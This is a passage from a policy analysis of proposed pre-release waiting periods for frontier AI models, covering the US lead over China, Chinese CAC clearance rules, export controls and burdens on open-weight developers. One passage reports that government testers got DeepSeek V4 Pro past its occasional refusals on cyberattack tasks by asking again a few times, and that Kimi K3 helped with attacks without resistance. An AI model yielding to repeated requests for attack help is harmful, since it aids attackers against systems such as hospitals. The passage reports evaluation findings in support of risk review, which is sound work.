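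The effect of a wait can also be measured by the work that models can do. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If the public gets each model W days late, the time horizon available to it is divided by 2^(W/110), which is 1.21 for 30 days, 1.33 for 45 and 1.77 for 90. The best public models now have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, so these waits would reduce it to about 22, 20 and 15 hours respectively.

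If Chinese models improve at the same rate, a lead of 187 days means US models can handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as Chinese models can. A 30-day wait would cut that to 2.7 times, and a 90-day wait to 1.8 times.

These factors depend only on the doubling time, which is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 10% change in the doubling time in either direction would put the factor for a 30-day wait between 1.19 and 1.24.

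But benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. At that slower rate, users would lose less from a month's wait than the factor of 1.21 implies.

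In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in cybersecurity, which implies growth by factors of 1.16, 1.24 and 1.55 over 30, 45 and 90 days. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. When ability rises in jumps like these, delaying a model like Mythos keeps the whole jump from the public for as long as the wait lasts, while delaying a minor update withholds little.

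### Does each wait add to the one before?

A lead of 187 days could easily absorb one 30-day wait. Opponents might object that a developer has to wait again for every new model, but the losses would add up only if each wait also delayed work on the next model.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, finishes a new model every 120 days. If it must wait 30 days before each release but keeps working in the meantime, it finishes models on days 0, 120, 240 and 360 and releases them on days 30, 150, 270 and 390. The four waits total 120 days, but each release is only 30 days late because the developer works on the next model during each wait.

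Now suppose the developer can't start on the next model until it has released the previous one. It finishes Heron on day 0 and releases it on day 30, finishes the second model on day 150 and releases it on day 180, and so on. The fourth model comes out on day 480, 120 days later than it would have without the wait.

| Delay to each release, in days | 30-day wait, work continues | 30-day wait, work stops | 45-day wait, work continues | 45-day wait, work stops | 90-day wait, work continues | 90-day wait, work stops |
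|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| Second model | 30 | 60 | 45 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Third model | 30 | 90 | 45 | 135 | 90 | 270 |
| Fourth model | 30 | 120 | 45 | 180 | 90 | 360 |

If work stops during every wait, a 90-day rule uses up a 187-day lead by the third model, and a 45-day rule uses up nearly all of it by the fourth. If work continues during the waits, neither rule ever uses up the lead.

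For real developers, only part of each wait delays the next model. If that fraction is f and the wait is W days, the kth release is W(1 + (k − 1)f) days late. With f at a quarter, a 30-day wait makes the fourth release about 53 days late, and a 90-day wait makes it about 158 days late.

Releasing a model can help its developer build the next one in three ways. It brings in revenue that pays for computing power, it produces data about how people use the model and where it fails, and it lets outside researchers discover things the developer can use. A large developer can probably do without most of this for a month. It still sells its previous model during the wait, so it loses only the extra revenue from the new one, and it can borrow or raise money against sales that are a few weeks away. A start-up with one product and little cash would find the wait harder, and for such a company f could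 be close to 1. If investors respond to government delays by valuing US developers less, the developers may also have less to spend on every later model.

### What can the developer do with the model while it waits?

If the wait covers only public release, the developer can use Heron from the day it is finished. Its engineers can have Heron write code, run experiments and help train its successor. They may have more computing power for this work because the developer isn't yet serving Heron to customers.

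This internal deployment has become one of the most important uses of a new model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

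Anthropic's own statements are consistent with the finding. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

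A release-only wait therefore does little to slow a race toward more powerful AI. Opponents can still argue that US companies would lose customers, but that is a smaller claim than Bessent's.

A rule that covered internal use would use up more of the lead. Suppose researchers work s times as fast with Heron as with the model before it. In W days without Heron, they do work that would take W/s days with it, so the next model arrives W(1 − 1/s) days late. A 30-day ban on internal use would delay the next model by 15 days if Heron doubles their speed, and by 5 days if it makes them 20% faster. The 20% speedup is probably more realistic for a single new model, because METR's doubling covers the combined effect of several generations.

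Unlike delays from a release-only wait, delays from a rule covering both internal use and release always accumulate. In the formula above, f becomes 1 − 1/s. Under a 30-day rule, the fourth model's release would be 75 days late if each model doubles the speed of research, or 45 days late if each adds 20%. Under a 90-day rule, it would be 225 or 135 days late. A 225-day delay is longer than CAISI's 187-day figure for the US lead.

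If each model doubled the speed of research, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which covers internal use, would set research back 30 to 45 days per generation. Under the same assumption, Anthropic's 14-day trial would set it back seven days.

### Would a wait also slow Chinese developers?

Releasing a model helps rivals as well as customers. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This requires access to the stronger model, so Chinese developers can't begin distilling Heron until its release unless someone steals it or leaks its answers.

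On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

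Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official saying Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

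Kimi K3's uneven results offer a little evidence that Moonshot distilled US models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused the company of distilling Anthropic's technology, and The Decoder thinks K3's weakness in cybersecurity supports the charge. If K3 learned from US models whose safeguards blocked the most dangerous requests, it couldn't have copied answers to those requests. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training K3 to write exploits.

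Suppose a fraction d of any delay to US releases also delays Chinese models, because Chinese models learn from US ones. A 30-day wait then shortens the US lead in public models by 30(1 − d) days, which is 24 days if d is 0.2 and nine if d is 0.7. US developers would meanwhile have had Heron to themselves for the full 30 days, so their lead inside the laboratories could grow. Officials who blame distillation for most of China's progress therefore have the least reason to fear a wait before release.

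The benefit lasts only as long as the wait, since Chinese developers can start collecting Heron's answers the day it comes out. To prevent distillation for longer, companies would have to detect and block the accounts that do it, which they can do with or without a waiting period.

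## Do Chinese developers face waiting periods of their own?

Chinese developers face a wait too, though mainly for one kind of release, while the race argument assumes that a wait would slow only US developers. Before a company offers a new chatbot to the public in mainland China, regulators test it, and they can keep it offline until they are satisfied. The best available estimate is that the process takes three to six months, longer than the 21 and 45 days in Senator Warner's bills. Meanwhile the company can use the model in-house, sell it to customers abroad, and probably publish the weights.

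### How a company clears a chatbot for the Chinese public

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This category generally includes every chatbot or image generator open to the public, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

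Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 who had guided AI companies through the process. They sometimes contradicted each other, but the usual sequence seems to be this:

1. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC. This is largely a formality. The original rules, written for recommendation algorithms, even let a company file up to ten working days after launch.
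2. The company assesses the safety of its own model and writes a report. It also hands over its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling training data and its user agreement.
3. The company files the model with the CAC's provincial office and sets up test accounts, so that officials or outside agencies can question the model before launch.
4. If the officials aren't satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. Nobody formally fails, but a company can stay in this loop for a long time.
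5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public register. The company must display the model's name and filing number in the product.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the same "dual filing" two years later, in which the algorithm is filed with the central administration and the generative AI service with the provincial one. An app that only calls a model already on the register can take the easier route of registering with a local office.

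Scholars disagree about whether this is licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many firms now only have to register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators created something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan. A company can't launch a public chatbot just because the CAC hasn't replied, so in practice China licenses these products.

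### What do the tests screen for?

The national standard for these assessments took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 kinds of unacceptable output. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, and nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 include leaked trade secrets, defamation and unreliable medical information.

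A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions meant to provoke output containing any of 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the rest. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all of them.

The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the company can't pass by making the model refuse everything about China.

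None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI escaping human control, though some dangerous answers might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security. The test grades a sample of answers, and a model that could break into a hospital network might still answer all 2,000 questions acceptably. The 90% threshold also suits content moderation better than catastrophic risk. A model could pass with 200 bad answers out of 2,000, which would be far too many if the questions were about making a pathogen.

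Other recent changes to China's rules only partly address catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025 a Chinese standards committee revised its AI safety governance framework, which now proposes grading risks and managing them throughout a system's life, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). That is broader than screening a model's answers, but the framework sets out principles and doesn't add a test before launch. A mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

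In April 2026 the CAC issued rules on services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that, before the rules took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced they would switch off customised agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested at losing their chat histories. Beijing evidently accepts that its rules will sometimes lead Chinese companies to withdraw popular products, even during a race with the US.

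### How long does clearance take?

The register grew from 64 services at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, 2026, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*). In February 2026 it held 796, alongside 481 applications that use models already filed (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*). Another 72 services in March and April bring the total to 868 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*).

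Few of these are frontier models. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counts 201 models on the capital's list, and developers had made 109 of them by fine-tuning models that were already registered.

It is harder to say how long a company waits, because the government publishes successful filings but not the number of companies still trying. The estimate of three to six months comes from *CAC Filing System*, a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, updated in May 2026.

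A rough calculation makes a wait of three to six months plausible for 2024. In May of that year, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, about 45% of them registered, which left roughly 168 unregistered. The register was growing by about 16 models a month, so if all 168 had been waiting, the CAC would have needed almost 11 months to clear them. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to file, and excluding those lowers the estimate to about seven months. Some of the other developers probably hadn't filed either, which would lower it further.

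Waits may have shortened since then. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline filing and cut companies' costs, and in 2025 the register grew by 446 services, or about 37 a month.

A developer may not have to repeat this process for each new model. After an important update, the standard requires only another in-house assessment, which is much lighter than several rounds with the regulator. But Article 17 also requires companies to file changes, and it isn't clear how large a change triggers another review by the regulator. If these reviews are rare, an established company such as DeepSeek waits mainly for its first product, while a US developer under Warner's bills would wait for every covered model.

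Opponents of a US waiting period might also suspect that Beijing clears its favourite companies faster, but there is little evidence either way. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so they at least knew early what it would require.

### What falls outside the Chinese rules?

The Measures don't apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so internal deployment needs no clearance. The requirements are much lighter for business services, although some of Bit Wise's sources said that officials interpret "public" broadly enough to include a few enterprise products. Bit Wise suggests that companies may launch abroad first while they wait for a decision at home.

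Publishing weights also seems to be outside the system, because the Measures regulate services, and a file that people download and run themselves isn't obviously a service. Anyone who uses the weights to build a public chatbot in mainland China still has to get clearance for the chatbot.

Warner's July bill, which covers both domestic and foreign commerce, has nearly the opposite scope:

| Use of a new model | Wait under China's public-service rules? | Wait under Warner's July bill? |
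|---|---|---|
| In-house, by the developer | No | Probably not |
| Public chatbot at home | Yes, until the CAC accepts the filing | Yes, 21 days |
| Service for businesses at home | Usually not | Yes, 21 days |
| Service for customers abroad | No | Yes, 21 days |
| Publishing the weights | Apparently not | Probably, 21 days |

Suppose a Chinese developer and a US developer finish their models, Crane and Heron, on 1 March, and the US has a 30-day window. Heron's developer can't release it anywhere until 31 March. Crane's developer can publish its weights and sell access abroad on 1 March, but must wait until some time between June and September to launch a chatbot in mainland China. Crane therefore has 30 days without competition from Heron outside China. Its longer wait inside China gives Heron no advantage, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there.

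Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 27 July 2026, allowing developers anywhere to download and adapt it, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). It is unclear whether the CAC had already cleared a public service using K3, so the release doesn't show whether Moonshot waited.

DeepSeek's record is no clearer. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) names DeepSeek among the services filed by 31 March 2025, about two months after the company published the weights of its R1 model. But the 346 services include some filed in earlier years, so DeepSeek may have filed before R1 existed.

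### Would the October 2026 export draft add a wait?

China may soon have a rule that does cover open weights. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The ministries took public comments until 15 November.

According to the Chinese article *No Escape* (Rong, 2026), the draft would restrict exports of a model if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The draft also covers some AI agents based on their abilities, such as those that can plan a task of 20 or more steps with high accuracy.

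The exemptions would let most releases through. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it wouldn't affect the published weights of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. A new open-source release would qualify for an automatic licence. *Commerce Ministry Explains Revised Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a Xinhua report in Chinese, quotes the ministry as saying that companies could basically export as soon as they reported. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API.

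That leaves transfers of ownership, licences to foreign companies and the installation of unpublished models abroad. Rong links the draft to Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Beijing prohibited the purchase in April 2026. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, and Baidu would face more restrictions on transferring it abroad than Moonshot would on K3.

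Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export a listed technology. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If that is right, the process took six days at most. This is the best evidence that leading Chinese companies get quick decisions, but it covers only two companies and a different procedure from the CAC's.

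The draft does address some catastrophic risks. It would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The ministry's reasons include preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. But these controls cover only exports, and a company could still release a dangerous model in China without anyone testing it for those abilities.

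The automatic licence could also become a real obstacle later, because once new open-weight releases need a licence, Beijing can slow them by taking longer over the paperwork. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If the authorities imposed such restrictions, Chinese developers could wait longer to release models abroad than American developers would under Warner's proposal, and the race argument would be much weaker.

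### Does China's example support a US wait?

Supporters of a US waiting period can say that China already has pre-release controls, stricter than most of the US proposals, and that its best models are still only months behind. Chinese companies have strict rules of their own, which Sacks leaves out when he complains that the rest of the world won't play by American rules. The Chinese system shows that an AI industry can grow quickly while regulators test its consumer products before launch.

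It is much less relevant to the race, because most measurements of the US lead can count a download or a service abroad as the release, and neither has to wait for the CAC. Opponents are right that the Chinese control is narrower, and probably right that open-weight developers can avoid it. On present evidence, their premise would be true if they restated it as "Chinese developers do not have to wait before releasing a model to the rest of the world".

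Congress could, like China, make developers wait only before launching consumer chatbots at home. US companies would then face little disadvantage abroad, but anyone who wanted to misuse a new model could get it from an overseas service or download its weights. A wait meant to keep a model like Mythos away from attackers has to cover overseas services and downloadable weights too, which China has not yet tried to delay.

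## Would a waiting period burden open-weight developers more than others?

A waiting period would most burden open-weight start-ups that have little to sell except a model capable enough to fall under the rule. University labs would mostly be below the usual thresholds, and Meta and Nvidia can afford to wait. Review before release is also more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall the weights after publication.

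The open-source objection combines four claims:

- Small developers can't afford to comply.
- Waiting costs more when the release is the developer's only product.
- The law might treat people who modify an open model as its developers.
- If US open models come out late, users will choose Chinese ones.

### Who would have to wait?

The answer depends on whether the law selects models by training compute, by the developer's revenue or by what the model can do.

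Suppose a university lab fine-tunes an open model with 70 billion parameters, training it a little further on a billion tokens (short pieces of text). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the lab uses about 4 × 10^20 operations. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, applies above 10^26 operations, more than 200,000 times as many.

Suppose a well-funded start-up trains an open-weight model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token, on 30 trillion tokens. That takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and just under the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Even above California's threshold, SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue of more than $500 million a year. Meta and Nvidia earn far more, so only a model's size or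 abilities could exempt them.

Neither law makes developers wait, but Congress could use their thresholds in a rule that does. Warner's July bill instead uses a capability test, which could cover the start-up's model if that model is good at finding software flaws. The White House's voluntary framework covers only closed-source models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so it exempts all three developers.

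| Rule | University fine-tune | Start-up's large open model | Open release by Meta or Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: above 10^26 operations | Exempt | Exempt in this example | Covered above 10^26 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk: above 10^25 operations | Exempt | Just exempt in this example | Covered above 10^25 |
| Warner's July bill: dangerous capability | Unclear | Covered if capable enough | Covered if capable enough |
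| White House framework: closed models only | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Compute is easy to measure before release, but it predicts danger poorly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. A capability test finds dangerous models more directly, but a small developer may not know whether its model is covered until someone has tested it.

### Can a small developer afford to comply?

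Giving the government access should burden an open-weight developer less than a closed one. Warner's July bill calls for the weights and the software needed to run them. An open-weight developer is about to publish nearly the same package, so it has few secrets left to protect.

The White House framework is much more demanding. Axios reports that participating developers would have to store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who uses it and limit their own employees' access during the 30-day review. A small company might struggle to set this up. The limits on employees would also prevent some of the in-house work that makes a wait less of a burden for large developers.

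Open-weight developers don't face those costs now, but they could. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies in August they were considering adding open models. If officials added them without relaxing the security requirements or exempting small companies, the complaint about compliance costs would be justified.

### What does a wait cost when the release is the product?

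An open-weight start-up has already given away its previous model, so it can't rely on sales of that model during a wait as a closed developer can. It may also depend on each new release to attract customers, staff and investors. A start-up that spends $5 million a month would spend $3.5 million during a 21-day wait and $7.5 million during a 45-day one, though some of that money would still pay for useful work on the next model.

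Many open-weight developers have other income, though. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, including those from other companies, and Meta sells advertising. Start-ups can charge for hosting or for adapting a model to a customer's needs. Reflection AI, a US start-up that builds open models, announced a data-centre partnership with South Korea in March.

Release timing matters because attention fades quickly. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, reports that engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Because those six weeks start at release, a 30-day wait beforehand would postpone them without shortening them.

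The main danger for the start-up is that someone else releases a better model while it waits. If better rivals appear at random about once every 60 days, the chance that at least one appears during a wait of W days is 1 − e^(−W/60). That is 30% for 21 days, 39% for 30 days and 53% for 45 days. A start-up whose model would have led the field for a few weeks might then never lead it.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a short delay doesn't have to ruin an open release. In July 2025 it postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests, then published the weights on 5 August. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) later found that downloads of the larger version were roughly 17 to 20 times its own benchmark for models of that size. But OpenAI is famous, and an unknown start-up might not recover from a delay as easily.

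### Would people who modify a model have to wait too?

This worry became prominent in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill from State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down completely, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably severe harm. It did not include a waiting period.

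Open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down copies running on other people's computers. They also feared that the bill would hold them responsible for models that other people made by modifying theirs. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown requirement would devastate the open-source community, because people would hesitate to build on a model that someone might switch off.

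Wiener's amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Under the amendments, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer only after spending more than $10 million and using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, about 70,000 times the compute in the university example.

But the original developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing catastrophic harm, so the amendments helped people who modify models more than companies like Meta that publish them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

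Most of the objection to SB 1047 doesn't apply to a simple waiting period, because a waiting period doesn't require developers to build a shutdown switch or take responsibility for derivative models. A developer could wait 30 days, publish the weights and have no further responsibility for what others do with them.

Warner's July bill could still bring both problems back. It gives developers seven days to withdraw a model released without NSA access, which is impossible once the weights are public. It also covers models that someone could modify to be dangerous, which, read literally, could include almost every fine-tuned version of a capable open model. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, and the NSA could not usefully test even a small fraction of them.

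Congress could fix this by exempting small modifications. European Commission guidelines already treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the 70-billion-parameter model's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the university's fine-tune would use about 1/5,000 of the compute needed to reach that threshold. SB 53 is less clear, since it counts compute from the original training run together with later fine-tuning. A lab that fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could be unsure whether the law covers it, even if the lab adds very little compute.

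The exemption would have a drawback, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. Regulators wouldn't see most of the modified versions, so they would have to test what people could turn the original model into.

### Would users turn to Chinese models?

Many already have. Several measures put Chinese open models well ahead of US ones:

| Measure | Date | Chinese share | US share |
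|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models since November 2023 | March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| New fine-tunes and other adaptations of those models | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Downloads of all models on Hugging Face over the previous year | March 2026 | 41% | Not given |
| Tokens processed by the top open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73% | Not given |
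| Tokens processed by Chinese and US models on OpenRouter | 3–9 August 2026 | 79% | 21% |

The August figures come from *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that used OpenRouter's public rankings. Lambert and Brand provide the figures for leading models and for OpenRouter in January. Hugging Face's 41% is lower partly because it covers all kinds of models, many of them from individuals with no clear national base.

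Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Automated systems may download a small model thousands of times, while a company may download a large one once and run it for a year. OpenRouter measures actual use, but only by developers who buy through it, so it misses most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fiftieth of California's threshold of 10^26. A waiting period with the same threshold would therefore exempt the models that account for most downloads.

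A wait matters more for large models. Lambert and Brand argue that users tend to pick the best open model, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in use. If a US model is narrowly the best open model for two months, a 30-day wait could cut that time in half. But Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that most of the capable open models are currently Chinese. A US model that would have been third-best on release loses much less from a month's delay.

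Businesses also care about price and control. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that companies are looking beyond American suppliers as Chinese models improve. Hugging Face finds that many Western organisations want commercially usable alternatives to Chinese models. Those organisations would probably still want one after a month's delay, if a US company had built one good enough to wait for.

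### Why is review more useful before the weights are public?

If testers find that a closed model can break into hospital networks, its developer can block those requests, ban users or take the model offline, as Anthropic did with two models in June. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options, because anyone can strip out the safeguards and run a copy on a system nobody monitors.

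Supporters of open models acknowledge this difference. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), a letter with well over 100 signatories, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It also argues that openness lets more people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Most of these benefits begin only once the weights are public, so a waiting period would delay them but not prevent them.

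During the wait, the developer could remove dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model, or decide not to publish the weights. Government testers could also use the model to look for flaws in widely used software, so that manufacturers could fix them and users such as hospitals could install the patches before the model is released. But 21 days is not long for retraining a model or for finding and patching flaws.

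The usual objection is that safety tests on an open model are pointless because users can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This argument is weak because the developer of a closed model can watch for and stop such attempts.

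A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends extra testing of open-weight models because malicious users can fine-tune them. Testers would learn what a determined attacker could do with the model, though perhaps not everything people will achieve with better tools a year later.

A rule is also much easier to enforce before publication, when the government has to deal with only one company that holds one set of weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that after publication, controls can work only at certain chokepoints. MacCarthy thinks hosting sites and cloud companies could still enforce a ban against most ordinary users. But a foreign intelligence service or a skilled criminal group would need only one copy.

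US officials had considered government review of open weights before the current proposals. *Policy Approaches*, part of a report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, discussed requiring developers to get government approval before releasing weights. Its example was models trained on biological data, which might make it easier to design and obtain biological weapons.

### How much risk does one more open model add?

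The main reply to the irreversibility argument is that a regulator should consider only a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, making another developer wait achieves little.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in 2025 support this reply. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed about as well as gpt-oss. Holding gpt-oss back would therefore have kept little from anyone who could download those models.

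The 2026 evidence on cyberattacks is more mixed. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, as a measure of how long defenders have before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. The safeguards on the open models it tested barely hindered its testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without resistance.

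Open models can make attacks cheaper as well. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A release can therefore add risk even if it offers attackers no new abilities.

How risky an open release appears depends largely on what it is compared with. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing it with both existing tools and proprietary models, and notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. For misuse, the fairer comparison is with what an attacker can already get and run without supervision, because a closed model that blocks dangerous requests and bans people who make them isn't equivalent to a downloaded model with its safeguards removed.

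Small increases in risk can also accumulate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63%. A regulator that compares each new model only with the latest one will miss this, so it should sometimes use an older baseline.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), citing 2024 work by Kapoor and colleagues, says it is still unclear how much risk open weights add overall. The marginal-risk reply is convincing for an open model no more dangerous than those already public, but it fails for the first open model to match a closed one like Mythos. Releasing that open model would give anyone abilities that K3 did not show in government tests. A capability threshold set just above the best existing open models would make only the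 second kind wait.

### Does review favour large companies?

Critics also say that large AI companies want regulation because their lawyers and government contacts help them handle it better than smaller rivals can. *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (Bolt, 2026) argues that these companies are using federal regulation to limit open-source competition.

The White House's handling of its framework gives some support to the general concern. In August officials previewed it for companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, while companies that weren't invited didn't know what it contained. Axios found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

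However, the framework excludes open models, and probably many less advanced closed ones too. Fortune notes that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer obstacles. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group. Nvidia is one of the world's largest companies, so open models have powerful supporters too.

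Large companies don't agree on the issue either. OpenAI reportedly supported a draft executive order in May that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly opposed (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026). James (2026) reported in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the letter's 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. The longer list of signatories that Microsoft published includes Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

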